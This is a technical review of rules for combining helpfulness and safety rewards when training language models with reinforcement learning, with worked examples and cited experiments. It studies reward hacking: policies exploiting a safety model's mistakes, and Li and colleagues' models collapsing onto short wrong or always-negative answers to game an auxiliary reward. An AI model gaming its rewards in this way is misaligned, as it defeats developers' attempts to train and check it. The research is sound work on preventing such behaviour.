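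Capping the helpfulness score weakens the policy's incentive to find the safety model's mistakes. In the reinforcement-learning version of the selection example, unsafe responses that passed scored 0.9 and safe ones 0.6. Capping the total at 0.7 reduces the share of those unsafe responses in the policy's output from 10% to 1.5% when β is 0.1, and from 69% to 3.9% when β is 0.05. The cap also removes the extra reward for safe responses that would have scored above 0.7, so the developer gives up some helpfulness. Capping the safety score would have no effect here, because the safety model gives these unsafe responses the same score as the safe ones.

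## Whether protection covers each response or only the average

Even if the reward models made no mistakes, a conjunctive aggregate might not protect every response. Training maximises an average over prompts and responses, and that average can be high while a few responses are terrible. The protection therefore depends on what the algorithm averages, and when. The worked examples below use hypothetical policies and scores and assume perfect reward models.

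### Combining before or after averaging

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent earns several rewards at once, distinguish two ways of reducing those rewards to one number. An algorithm can combine the scores of each outcome and then average the totals, which gives the expected scalarised return. Or it can average each score over all outcomes and then combine the averages, which gives the scalarised expected return. For helpfulness h, safety s and a combining rule g, these are

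> combine, then average: average of g(h, s)
>
> average, then combine: g(average of h, average of s)

Applying g to the average scores gives the same result as averaging g over the responses when g is a weighted sum, but *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that the two lead to different best policies when it isn't. For example, a policy might answer half its prompts in full, dangerous detail (h = 1, s = 0) and refuse the other half unhelpfully (h = 0, s = 1). Both scores average 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25, but the product for each response is zero, so the average product is zero. A policy that always scores 0.45 on both gets about 0.20 either way. Averaging first therefore favours the first policy, even though none of its answers is both safe and helpful.

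*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has a combined return of zero in every episode.

For the product, the gap between the two calculations is a covariance:

> average of (h · s) = (average of h) · (average of s) + covariance of h and s

The covariance between helpfulness and safety is negative when a policy's most helpful responses tend to be its most dangerous. Averaging each reward across responses before combining the rewards leaves out this covariance. The minimum, the geometric mean and the soft minimum are concave, so combining the rewards for each response and then averaging never gives a higher score than averaging first.

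Whether to combine the objectives first or average across runs first depends on whether good outcomes can make up for bad ones. According to *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024), an algorithm should combine first if the quality of a single run matters, and average first if the quality of the average run matters. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average. Averaging first suits a policy that runs many times while its returns accumulate, a condition that *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) takes from the 2014 survey.

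A chat model runs many times, and some of its minor faults, such as wordy answers, plausibly add up across responses. But if one answer helps somebody build a bomb, safe answers to other people don't compensate for it. For severe harms, combining the reward scores for each response before averaging looks like the better fit. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls that approach "naturally risk-aware", though it also reports that averaging first is more common in single-agent planning and reinforcement learning.

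### Which methods average first

OpenAI's product reward for GPT-5, the log-sigmoid sum, the Inada transformation and the soft minimum all combine each response's scores before averaging across responses. Safe RLHF averages first, because its limit applies to the average cost.

MaxMin-RLHF also averages first, although its name suggests a conjunctive rule. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, wanted a model that serves minorities as well as majorities, so they trained a separate reward model for each group of people. Their objective is

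> maximise over policies: the lowest group's average reward − β · KL

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy on that group's reward alone.

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users with opposed preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons predicted 71.6% of the majority's preferences but only 42% of the minority's. On another pair of groups, a policy trained on a similarly lopsided reward model beat the starting model in 56.0% of comparisons for one group and 45.0% for the other. With MaxMin-RLHF, those win rates were 57.8% and 55.6%. This is good evidence that MaxMin-RLHF is fair between groups on average, which was their goal, but it doesn't show how bad the worst responses were for either group.

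The same objective, applied to helpfulness and safety instead of groups, would reduce to a weighted sum, because the lowest of several averages is also the lowest value that any weighted average of them can take. *MPO* (2025) uses this connection to describe MaxMin-RLHF as a generalisation of weighted-sum training. With a KL penalty, the best policy under this objective is also the best for some fixed weighting of the two rewards, so within a single response, higher helpfulness can still offset lower safety at a constant rate. Only a reward with the lowest average gets any weight, so safety gets none if the best policy's average safety score is higher than its average helpfulness score.

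Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, start from a rule for individual responses but train on averages. Their rule is the weighted p-norm,

> g = ( α₁ · r₁ᵖ + … + αₘ · rₘᵖ )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

where the r's are non-negative scores and the weights α add up to 1. It equals the weighted average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p nears zero, and approaches the minimum as p falls towards −∞. Values between 0 and 1 offer limited protection. At p = 0.5 with equal weights, a response with perfect helpfulness and zero safety still scores 0.25.

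Maximising this rule directly requires new training whenever the weights or p change. Xiong and Singh instead define a target set of all combinations of average scores whose p-norm is at least c. Their algorithm computes the current policy's average scores, finds the nearest point in the target set, and uses the direction towards that point as the weights for an ordinary weighted sum. It then finds the best policy for that sum and repeats. In practice, they built each new policy by combining models already trained for the separate objectives, so seven rounds needed almost no further training.

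The theoretical version of the algorithm returns a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. A mixture can reach the target even if some of its policies are unsafe and others overcautious, as in the half-dangerous policy above. For p = −∞, Xiong and Singh prove that if c is close to the best achievable value, the lowest average score will also be close to that value, but the theorem does not limit how low an individual response can score.

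Xiong and Singh compared their method with a baseline that applies the p-norm to each response's scores, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. At p = 0.5 with equal weights, their policy finished 0.015 from the target set and the baseline finished 1.314 from it. This doesn't show that combining scores within each response works badly in general, because the distance depends on average scores, which only their method was trained on. The baseline also had to replace every negative score with zero, so it couldn't distinguish slightly harmful responses from very harmful ones. Xiong and Singh suspect that this left the baseline with no signal to improve.

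They also claim better results than MaxMin-RLHF at p = −∞. This holds for harmlessness and helpfulness, where the lower of the two averages was 0.034 with their method and −0.135 with MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, the lower average was 1.097 with their method and 1.146 with MaxMin-RLHF, so MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better by their own criterion.

| Method | What the rule applies to | Can other responses make up for a dangerous one? |
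|---|---|---|
| Product, soft minimum, log-sigmoid sum | The scores of each response | Yes, by raising the average total |
| Gating | The scores of each response | Yes, by raising the average total |
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Yes, if the average stays within the limit |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Average reward of each group | Yes |
| Xiong and Singh's algorithm | Average of each score | Yes |

### Trading safety across prompts

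Even rules that combine the scores for each response first, such as the product or the minimum, can let safety on some prompts be traded for helpfulness on others, because training still averages the combined scores. Suppose a bold policy scores 0.9 for helpfulness on every prompt and 1 for safety on 99% of them, but 0 for safety on the remaining 1%. A careful policy scores 0.85 for helpfulness and 1 for safety on every prompt. Under either rule, the bold policy averages 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and the careful one 0.85, so training rewards the bold policy more, even though it is completely unsafe on one prompt in a hundred. This would remain true until the unsafe share reached about 5.6%.

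The geometric mean also ranks the bold policy first, by 0.939 to 0.922. Gating doesn't change the ranking, because the averages are again 0.891 and 0.85.

Under these rules, no response can score below zero, so the worst possible response lowers the average no more than losing the score of one good response would. A developer can increase the penalty by giving unsafe responses a negative total. In this example, the careful policy wins once each unsafe response scores below about −4.1. Taking the logarithm of the product also increases the penalty, but not always by enough to change the result. If the bold policy's unsafe responses score 0.01 for safety instead of 0, it still wins, with an average of −0.151 against −0.163. The careful policy wins only if that safety score is below about 0.003.

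A constraint on average safety can do better here, even though it doesn't apply to each response. Requiring an average of at least 0.999 rules out the bold policy, which averages 0.99. The developer can set that limit directly, whereas with the product, the acceptable rate of disasters depends on how much helpfulness comes with them.

The choice between a bold policy and a careful one arises because the same parameters produce every response. An update that makes the model more forthcoming about household chemistry may also make it more forthcoming about explosives. If the response to each prompt could be set independently, a policy could give the bold answers where they are safe and the careful answers elsewhere, and it would score higher than either of the two.

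A large enough model can learn to tell such prompts apart, but it needs examples. The medical experiments in *RVPO* used 96 prompts per training step. If a category made up 1% of the data, 38% of steps that size would contain no prompts from it, while every step would reward extra helpfulness on the other prompts. A developer can sample dangerous prompts more often, which raises their weight in the average.

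### What the KL penalty leaves behind

With unlimited capacity, the best policy under a KL penalty has the closed form given in the first section. It follows in a few lines. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximise the average of

> g(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

over its own responses y. With Z as the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, the closed form is

> π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( g(y)/β ) / Z

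Taking logarithms and rearranging gives g(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for g turns the objective into

> β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Each prompt has its own Z, so with a fixed β, rewards on one prompt don't affect the best responses to another. If the developer instead limits the average KL divergence over all prompts, a large change on one prompt leaves less room for changes on others.

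The formula also shows how much unsafe behaviour remains after training. Ideal training multiplies the odds of a response scoring 0.8 over one scoring 0 by exp(0.8/β), which is about 2,981 when β is 0.1 but only about 5 when β is 0.5. If the starting model answers some prompt with a dangerous response that scores 0 99% of the time, and with a safe one that scores 0.8 the rest of the time, the trained model still gives the dangerous answer 3% of the time when β is 0.1 and 95% of the time when β is 0.5, even though the aggregate ranks the two answers correctly in both cases.

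A logarithmic aggregate, g = log(h · s), instead gives a response with zero safety a probability of exactly zero at any β, because the multiplier exp(g/β) becomes (h · s)^(1/β). No ordinary language model can reach that optimum, because the softmax function it uses to calculate next-token probabilities never returns zero. Every trainable policy would therefore have an average reward of minus infinity. A developer has to set a floor on the product, which makes the penalty for a dangerous response finite again, though still high. With a floor of 0.01 and β at 0.5, the factor of 5 becomes 6,400.

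Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that the best policies for different values of β are all blends of the starting model and a single trained model. They could therefore imitate a new β by mixing the two models' outputs, without retraining. They asked versions of a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card. The starting model gave instructions. A blend equivalent to six times the original β refused to condone the crime but then gave a general overview of how to commit it. The trained model, at the original β, warned the user against it. At a tenth of the original β, the answer began to lose coherence.

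Even if the reward models judge safety perfectly, a developer can't simply lower β until unsafe answers vanish, because answers may become less coherent if no reward measures coherence. Liu and colleagues also point out that the closed form describes the best of all possible policies. Nobody can compute Z, a sum over every possible response, so training adjusts a model's parameters to approximate that policy.

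### What scoring within a group hides

GRPO scores each response only relative to its group, so it rewards the least unsafe response even when all of them are unsafe, as the first section showed. For example, safety scores of 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12 produce the same advantages as 0.88, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92, because the last response is 1.41 standard deviations above average in both groups.

Rewarding the least bad response moves the policy in the right direction. Subtracting the average alone wouldn't change which policy training favours in the long run, but dividing by the standard deviation does, because it changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of 16 where 15 responses score 1, the remaining response gets a normalised score of −3.87 whether it originally scored 0.99 or 0. A trivial flaw on one prompt can then affect the policy as strongly as a severely harmful response on another,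 which undoes much of the intended effect of a steeper penalty for severe harm.

Some algorithms, including Dr. GRPO and the one used to train DeepSeek-V3.2, leave out the division. *GDPO* tested this by training a small model to call software tools. The model learned to make correct calls as well as it did with the paper's own method, but the reward for using the required format failed to converge.

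### Standardising each reward separately

GDPO standardises each reward, adds the results, and then standardises the totals across the whole batch. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and training occasionally failed to converge without it.

Standardising each reward separately stops a reward with a wide range from dominating one with a narrow range, but a high score on one reward can still offset a low score on another. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. With equal weights, the standardised scores cancel exactly, so all three responses tie. *GDPO* uses this example but states that its method would give the responses non-zero advantages where GRPO gives none.

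Standardising each reward separately before combining them can also lose the protection that the product gives. Suppose four responses all score 0 for safety, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for helpfulness. Every product is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If the scores are standardised separately, every safety score becomes 0, which now means average, and the most helpful of the four dangerous responses gets an advantage of +1.34 before the batch step. The soft minimum with k = 2 reduces this to 0.31 but still ranks that response first. This happens even though the reward models scored every response correctly.

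In *RVPO*'s medical experiments, each criterion for a good answer had a priority, such as 1.0 if essential and 0.3 if optional. Multiplying the scores by these priorities had no effect, because standardising each criterion's scores divides out any weight applied beforehand. Ordinary GRPO preserves the relative weights because it adds the weighted rewards before standardising the total.

*GDPO* applies its weights after standardising, which preserves them. Apple's researchers tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model and got mixed results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions. The final score rose from 0.026 to 0.213 for GDPO but fell from 0.204 to 0.078 for the soft minimum, with only one training run for each. In a separate test with five runs, they gave the weakest criterion a weight of 0.2. Its influence on the total fell to 30% of an equal share under the strict minimum, but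 only to 83% under the soft minimum.

*GDPO* also found that weighting the rewards can fail when one goal is much easier than another, because the model tends to pursue the easier reward whatever its weight. It recommends gating instead, where the easier reward counts only when the harder one reaches a threshold.

Gating helpfulness on the raw safety score makes the absolute level of safety matter again, because the algorithm checks the threshold before standardising the rewards. In the group with safety scores from 0.08 to 0.12 and a threshold of 0.5, no response earns credit for helpfulness, so only the differences in safety affect the update. If all four responses score exactly 0 for safety, neither reward varies and the group has no effect, so the policy isn't rewarded for its most useful dangerous answer but doesn't learn a safe one either.

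## Whether training finds responses that pass every reward model

Training can fail to produce safe and helpful responses even when the rule for combining rewards ranks them above all others, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses to a prompt pass both a helpfulness test and a safety test. The chance that none of 8 sampled responses passes both is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. If each test scores 0 or 1, the minimum and the product of the two scores are 0 for every response in such a group. The advantages are then all zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

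Summing the rewards provides a training signal far more often than rewarding only responses that pass both tests. If a response has an independent 10% chance of passing each test, 1% of responses pass both, but 19% pass at least one. About 81% of groups of 8 contain a response that passes at least one test. However, a useful but dangerous answer gets the same reward as a safe but useless one.

Larger groups help only gradually. At the same 1% pass rate, 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64 contain a response that passes both tests. Adding tests makes responses that pass them all rarer. If a policy passes each test half the time and the tests are independent, one in 32 responses passes all 5 tests, but only about one in 131,000 passes all 17.

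Graded scores reduce the problem, because the minimum is then higher for a near miss than for a complete failure. When scores are multiplied, a small floor under each one has a similar effect. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ByteDance system that chooses what online shoppers see and is trained on a geometric mean of four scores. The system rescales each score within the group, so without a floor, the worst response on any goal would score zero overall, however well it did on the other three. A floor of 0.0001 prevents this. With equal weights, a response at the floor on one goal and perfect on the rest would score 0.1.

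Standardising each score before taking the minimum also restores a training signal, but the signal can favour the wrong responses. Suppose 12 of 16 responses pass only the safety test and the other 4 pass only the helpfulness test. The raw minimum is 0 for all of them. After standardising, failing safety gives a score of −1.73 and failing helpfulness gives −0.58, so the minimum favours the safe but useless responses. If the pass rates were reversed, it would favour the dangerous ones, because the rule pushes the policy towards whichever test most of the group already passes.

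### Why the easier reward wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues explain why their model learned to give short wrong answers when a sum rewarded both correctness and brevity. They analyse a single prompt with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each is 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions, which earn the rewards with these probabilities:

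| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Real attempt | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The parameter η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how often a real attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both rewards. The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward, but a real attempt sometimes earns nothing.

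A rule is symmetric if swapping the two scores leaves the total unchanged. Writing f for the rule, with the primary score first, the shortcut's advantage in expected reward is

> (1 − η) · (1 − ρ) · ( f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) )

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and passing one test earns more reward than passing none. Li and colleagues prove that, under those conditions, GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, even if real attempts are more likely at the start.

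With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, a real attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut 10%, but the average of the two rewards is 0.505 for the attempt and 0.55 for the shortcut. Training therefore loses almost all of the accuracy to raise the average reward by 0.045.

The theorem describes the long run and replaces each random update with its expected value. In one of Li and colleagues' calculations with these parameters, the policy began with 45% of its probability on real attempts and 5% on the shortcut. The probability of real attempts rose at first, and the shortcut took about 10,000 updates to reach 99%. A short training run could end before the shortcut becomes dominant.

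The minimum and the product fall outside the theorem because passing one test earns no more than failing both. Shortcuts and real attempts have the same expected reward, η, so neither rule steers training toward one over the other. If the rewards are incompatible and η is 0, the combined reward provides no training signal.

Softening a conjunctive rule can make the theorem apply to it again. With a floor of 0.01 on each score, the product is 0.0001 for a response that fails both tests and 0.01 for one that passes only one. When no response in a group passes both, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps the small gap between these products from weakening the training signal.

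The log-sigmoid sum has a related problem when scores are pass-or-fail. Each term can take only two values, so if both terms have the same settings, the total rises by the same amount for each test passed. GRPO then calculates the same advantages as it would for a plain sum. Li and colleagues trained models with each sum and found no difference beyond random variation.

### Gating on an anchor

Li and colleagues propose gating the auxiliary reward on the primary one, which they call the anchor. For pass-or-fail rewards, with R as the anchor and Rₖ as the others, the total is

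> R · ( 1 + Σ λₖRₖ ) / ( 1 + Σ λₖ )

where each λₖ sets how much an auxiliary reward matters. With one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, a short wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. In the example above, a real attempt now has a higher expected reward than the shortcut by 0.405.

A second theorem shows that GRPO then converges on real attempts from any starting point, for any positive λ, if attempts sometimes succeed. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward has the lowest score in its group, so its advantage is never positive.

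Gating also provides a training signal more often than the minimum does. In the opening example, where 10% of responses pass each test, 57% of groups of 8 responses contain at least one that passes the anchor, while 8% contain one that passes both tests. Gating still provides no signal on prompts where no response passes the anchor.

Lowering the auxiliary reward's weight in a sum is less reliable. On a hard prompt where no response in the group is correct, each response's reward is either 0 or the auxiliary weight. Standardising these rewards within the group produces full-sized advantages even when the weight is tiny.

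To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure each copy's KL divergence from the starting model, per token on the copy's own responses, and choose the reward whose copy diverged least. They reason that a shortcut is usually something the starting model almost never writes, so a copy that learns one should diverge more. Measuring on the starting model's responses would miss the shortcut because they would rarely contain it.

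On the two Qwen models, the auxiliary rewards moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far as the correctness reward did, so the procedure always chose correctness. The procedure assumes that at least one reward has no shortcut. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward measures what the developer wants.

### What training produced

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems for 500 steps, with no KL penalty in the main comparisons. In one setting, the auxiliary reward gave a point to any response under 200 tokens. In the other, it gave a point to any response with a negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. The table gives pass@4, the share of unseen problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

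| Training reward | Brief, 1.7B | Negative, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Anchor gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the minimum did no better than the sum, and both models ended up writing nine-token answers. Gating kept most of the accuracy while shortening responses from 328 to 220 tokens on the smaller model and from 310 to 175 on the larger one.

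Training on the minimum failed here because it missed policies with a higher average minimum, which training with the gate found. With pass-or-fail scores, the average minimum is the share of responses that are both short and correct. At 1.7B, that share was 0.6% for the starting model, 12.5% after training on the minimum and 16.4% after training with the gate. At 4B, it was 20.5% after training on the minimum and 33.2% after training with the gate. Training on the minimum settled on bare guesses, which are always short and occasionally right, because they were an easy improvement over the starting model.

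Training the 1.7B model on the minimum reward had a different problem with negative answers. A response could earn a reward only on the few problems whose correct answer was negative, so accuracy improved slowly but didn't collapse. The larger model's accuracy collapsed, and it gave negative answers 76% of the time.

In their Lagrangian experiments, Li and colleagues maximised correctness while requiring at least half of the responses to earn the auxiliary reward, so they didn't test a constraint that protects correctness. To treat correctness as Safe RLHF treats safety, they would have had to put the constraint on correctness and maximise brevity.

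The Lagrangian runs show how hard it can be to reverse a collapse. Once more than half of the responses earned the auxiliary reward, that reward's weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. But in the brevity setting, the models kept giving nine-token answers. If every response in a group is a bare guess, the correctness reward has no worked solution to reinforce.

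A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either, although Li and colleagues tried it only with the sum and at only two strengths. At β = 0.01 the models still collapsed, and at β = 1 they barely learned. A weighted sum with 90% of the weight on correctness worked for negative answers at 4B, with a pass@4 of 0.616, but failed in the other three cases.

Training with a conjunctive rule doesn't always make accuracy collapse. Two Llama models, which solved about half of a different set of maths problems before training, kept an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.62 when trained on the minimum of the correctness and brevity rewards. Accuracy reached 0.77 with correctness-only training, and 0.66 and 0.63 with gating. The models could already reason within the length limit, which probably helped. But when the negative-answer reward replaced the brevity reward, training on the minimum made accuracy collapse in both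 models.

Gating has limits too. On Qwen3-1.7B with the brevity reward, 39% of the gated model's responses were short and wrong, because the gate scores a short wrong answer no lower than a long wrong one. Changing λ sixteen-fold made little difference, and accuracy stayed between 0.25 and 0.28.

### When safety is the easy reward

The protected reward in these experiments was correctness, which was hard to earn and which a program can check exactly. The auxiliary rewards were artificial, and none measured safety. For a chat model, safety is often the easier reward, because the model can always earn it by refusing.

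If no answer to a request can earn both rewards, and attempts to help sometimes earn neither, the theorem predicts that training on the sum of the rewards will lead the model to refuse every time, which is safe but unhelpful. If attempts always earn the helpfulness reward, the model will settle on whichever behaviour is more common at the start, so a model that was previously trained only to be helpful would go on giving dangerous answers.

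On many requests, a careful answer could earn both. Suppose an attempt is always useful, but is safe only with probability q, and suppose a refusal is always safe but scores 0 for helpfulness. The expected rewards are then:

| Rule | Refusal | Attempt | Attempt when q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | (1 + q)/2 | 0.55 |
| Minimum or product | 0 | q | 0.1 |
| Gating with safety as the anchor | 1/(1 + λ) | q | 0.1 |

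The average and the minimum both favour attempting an answer over refusing, even when nine in ten attempts are dangerous. The minimum does so because it gives a refusal no more credit than a dangerous answer. Gating with λ = 1 gives a refusal 0.5, so it favours refusing until more than half of attempts are safe. With λ = 4, it favours attempts once more than one in five are safe. The value of λ matters a great deal here, although Li and colleagues' theorem holds for any positive value.

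If a refusal gets partial credit for helpfulness, say 0.3, the minimum of its scores is 0.3, and attempts to answer must be safe more than 30% of the time to earn a higher average reward. The helpfulness score given to refusals therefore determines how often attempts can be unsafe before training favours refusing.

Li and colleagues didn't test these inferences, which come from simple models. Their method for choosing an anchor might well select safety if the model already refuses readily, because training on safety alone would change such a model little. A developer who has decided that safety comes first can simply make it the anchor.

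### Conjunctive rules with graded scores

Conjunctive rules did much better in Gao and colleagues' work on drug molecules, where the scores were graded. The aim was to improve a molecule's weak properties without worsening its good ones. With 20 candidates to choose from, the starting model succeeded for 33.7% of molecules. Training on a plain average reduced the success rate to 24.2%, and averaging separately standardised scores reduced it to 9.5%. Training on a geometric mean raised it from 33.7% to 39.7%, and a soft minimum raised it to 37.3%. Putting the properties on a common scale with sigmoids raised the rate further, to 48.9% with the geometric mean and 47.0% with the soft minimum.

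The starting model could already complete a third of the tasks, so it had successes to learn from during training. That may explain the good results as much as the graded scores do. Success was measured by software that predicts molecular properties, not by laboratory tests.

### The soft minimum on medical questions

*RVPO* has the most extensive comparison of strict and soft minimums. Apple's researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt had between 5 and 17 criteria for a good answer, and GPT-4o mini judged whether a response met each one. The researchers standardised the scores within groups of 16, so even the strict minimum gave a training signal when no response met every criterion.

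They tested the models on HealthBench, which scores medical answers for communication, instruction following, accuracy, awareness of context and completeness. It does not measure resistance to harmful requests. Each figure below averages five training runs. The first figure is from the best of six checkpoints, and the second is from the last, after 300 steps.

| Aggregate | 3B, best / final | 7B, best / final | 14B, best / final |
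|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| Weighted sum | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| Average of standardised scores | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
| Strict minimum | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

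At the best checkpoint, the soft minimum's advantage is modest. It ties with the strict minimum at 3B, and with the weighted sum and the variance penalty at 7B. The researchers picked the best checkpoint by its HealthBench score, so a developer would also need a test like HealthBench to know which checkpoint to keep.

The larger differences appear at the end of training. The average of standardised scores fell from 0.192 to 0.022 at 7B and from 0.207 to 0.042 at 14B, while the soft minimum kept most of its gains. The soft minimum finished above the strict one at every size. The gap is about three standard errors at 7B but only about one and a half at the other two sizes, so some doubt remains after five runs. At 7B, the variance penalty and the single overall score finished slightly higher than the soft minimum.

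Some evidence suggests that the soft minimum shifts training towards the qualities on which a model scores poorly. With the plain average of standardised scores, the best 7B checkpoints scored 43.1% for communication and 12.3% for completeness. In a single 7B run, the soft minimum improved completeness, accuracy and awareness of context but somewhat worsened communication and instruction following.

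### Sensitivity to k

The soft minimum's parameter k has a large and erratic effect. *RVPO* reports single runs at 7B with k held constant or raised steadily during training:

| k | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 rising to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| 1 rising to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Strict minimum | 0.191 | 0.000 |

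Starting at 1 instead of 0.5 reduced the final score from 0.204 to zero. Some of this difference must be chance, because each score comes from a single run and final scores varied a lot between runs.

Apple's researchers chose the schedule from 0.5 to 2 because of its final score of 0.204 on the same benchmark. Over five runs at 7B, its final score averaged 0.152, well below that. The results at 3B and 14B are a fairer test because the researchers used the schedule unchanged there, and it still finished first at both sizes.

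They also suggest estimating a suitable scale for k from the first few training steps, as twice the average size of the lowest standardised score divided by the average variance across criteria. In their runs the estimate settled near 4.4, well above the values in their chosen schedule. They haven't validated it as a way of choosing k.

### Other tasks and a noisy judge

The gains didn't carry over to other tasks. Apple's researchers trained smaller models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the required format. Models trained with the soft minimum reached good formatting sooner, but their accuracy on a public test of tool use was about the same as with the average, at 71.9% for both on the 1.5B model and 80.4% against 80.7% on the 3B model. Models trained on science questions also showed no clear difference in single runs on a 198-question test.

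The final experiment in *RVPO* tested whether taking a minimum would amplify a reward model's mistakes. The researchers randomly flipped some of the judge's verdicts on the criterion where the 3B model usually did worst, then measured how much weight each rule gave that criterion. A weight of 1 is an equal share.

| Judge's errors on one criterion | Soft minimum | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.01 | 0.92 |
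| A quarter of verdicts flipped | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Half of verdicts flipped | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes turned into fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Flipping half of a criterion's verdicts leaves no information in them, yet the strict minimum gave that criterion about 2.1 times an equal share of the weight. The soft minimum gave it about 1.2 times. Neither rule distinguishes mistaken low scores from correct ones, but the soft minimum puts less weight on low scores.

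The errors had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores, which changed by less than 0.01 in either direction. But the test was mild. It corrupted only one of several criteria, at one model size, and the errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to exploit. No condition made the judge consistently too lenient, the error that matters most for safety.

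## What chat models trained this way have shown

The experiments in the previous section were mostly on maths problems, drug molecules and medical answers. Fewer researchers have trained chat models on helpfulness and safety together and compared them with a control. Most report gains in both, but these gains are evidence about the rule for combining rewards only if the control model differs in little besides that rule.

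### Safe-completions against refusals

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of OpenAI's o4-mini. One learned to comply or refuse, as o3 had, and the other received safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other fine-tuning data. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, but those two also differ in many other ways.

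All four models were tested on the approximately 9,000 ChatGPT prompts described in the first section. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity, and the rest concerned hate, sensitive information or sexual content. One grader classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious. Another scored the safe answers for helpfulness, from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full and detailed answer.

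In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts probably comes from the helpfulness scale, on which a refusal that adds safety advice scores 2 and one that offers concrete alternatives scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two without giving malicious users what they asked for. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

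Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. The share of answers with the worst safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model than for the refusal-trained model, and half as large for GPT-5 as for o3.

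The remaining failures were also milder. Another grader, again without the policy, rated how much harm each unsafe answer could do. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers. The controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

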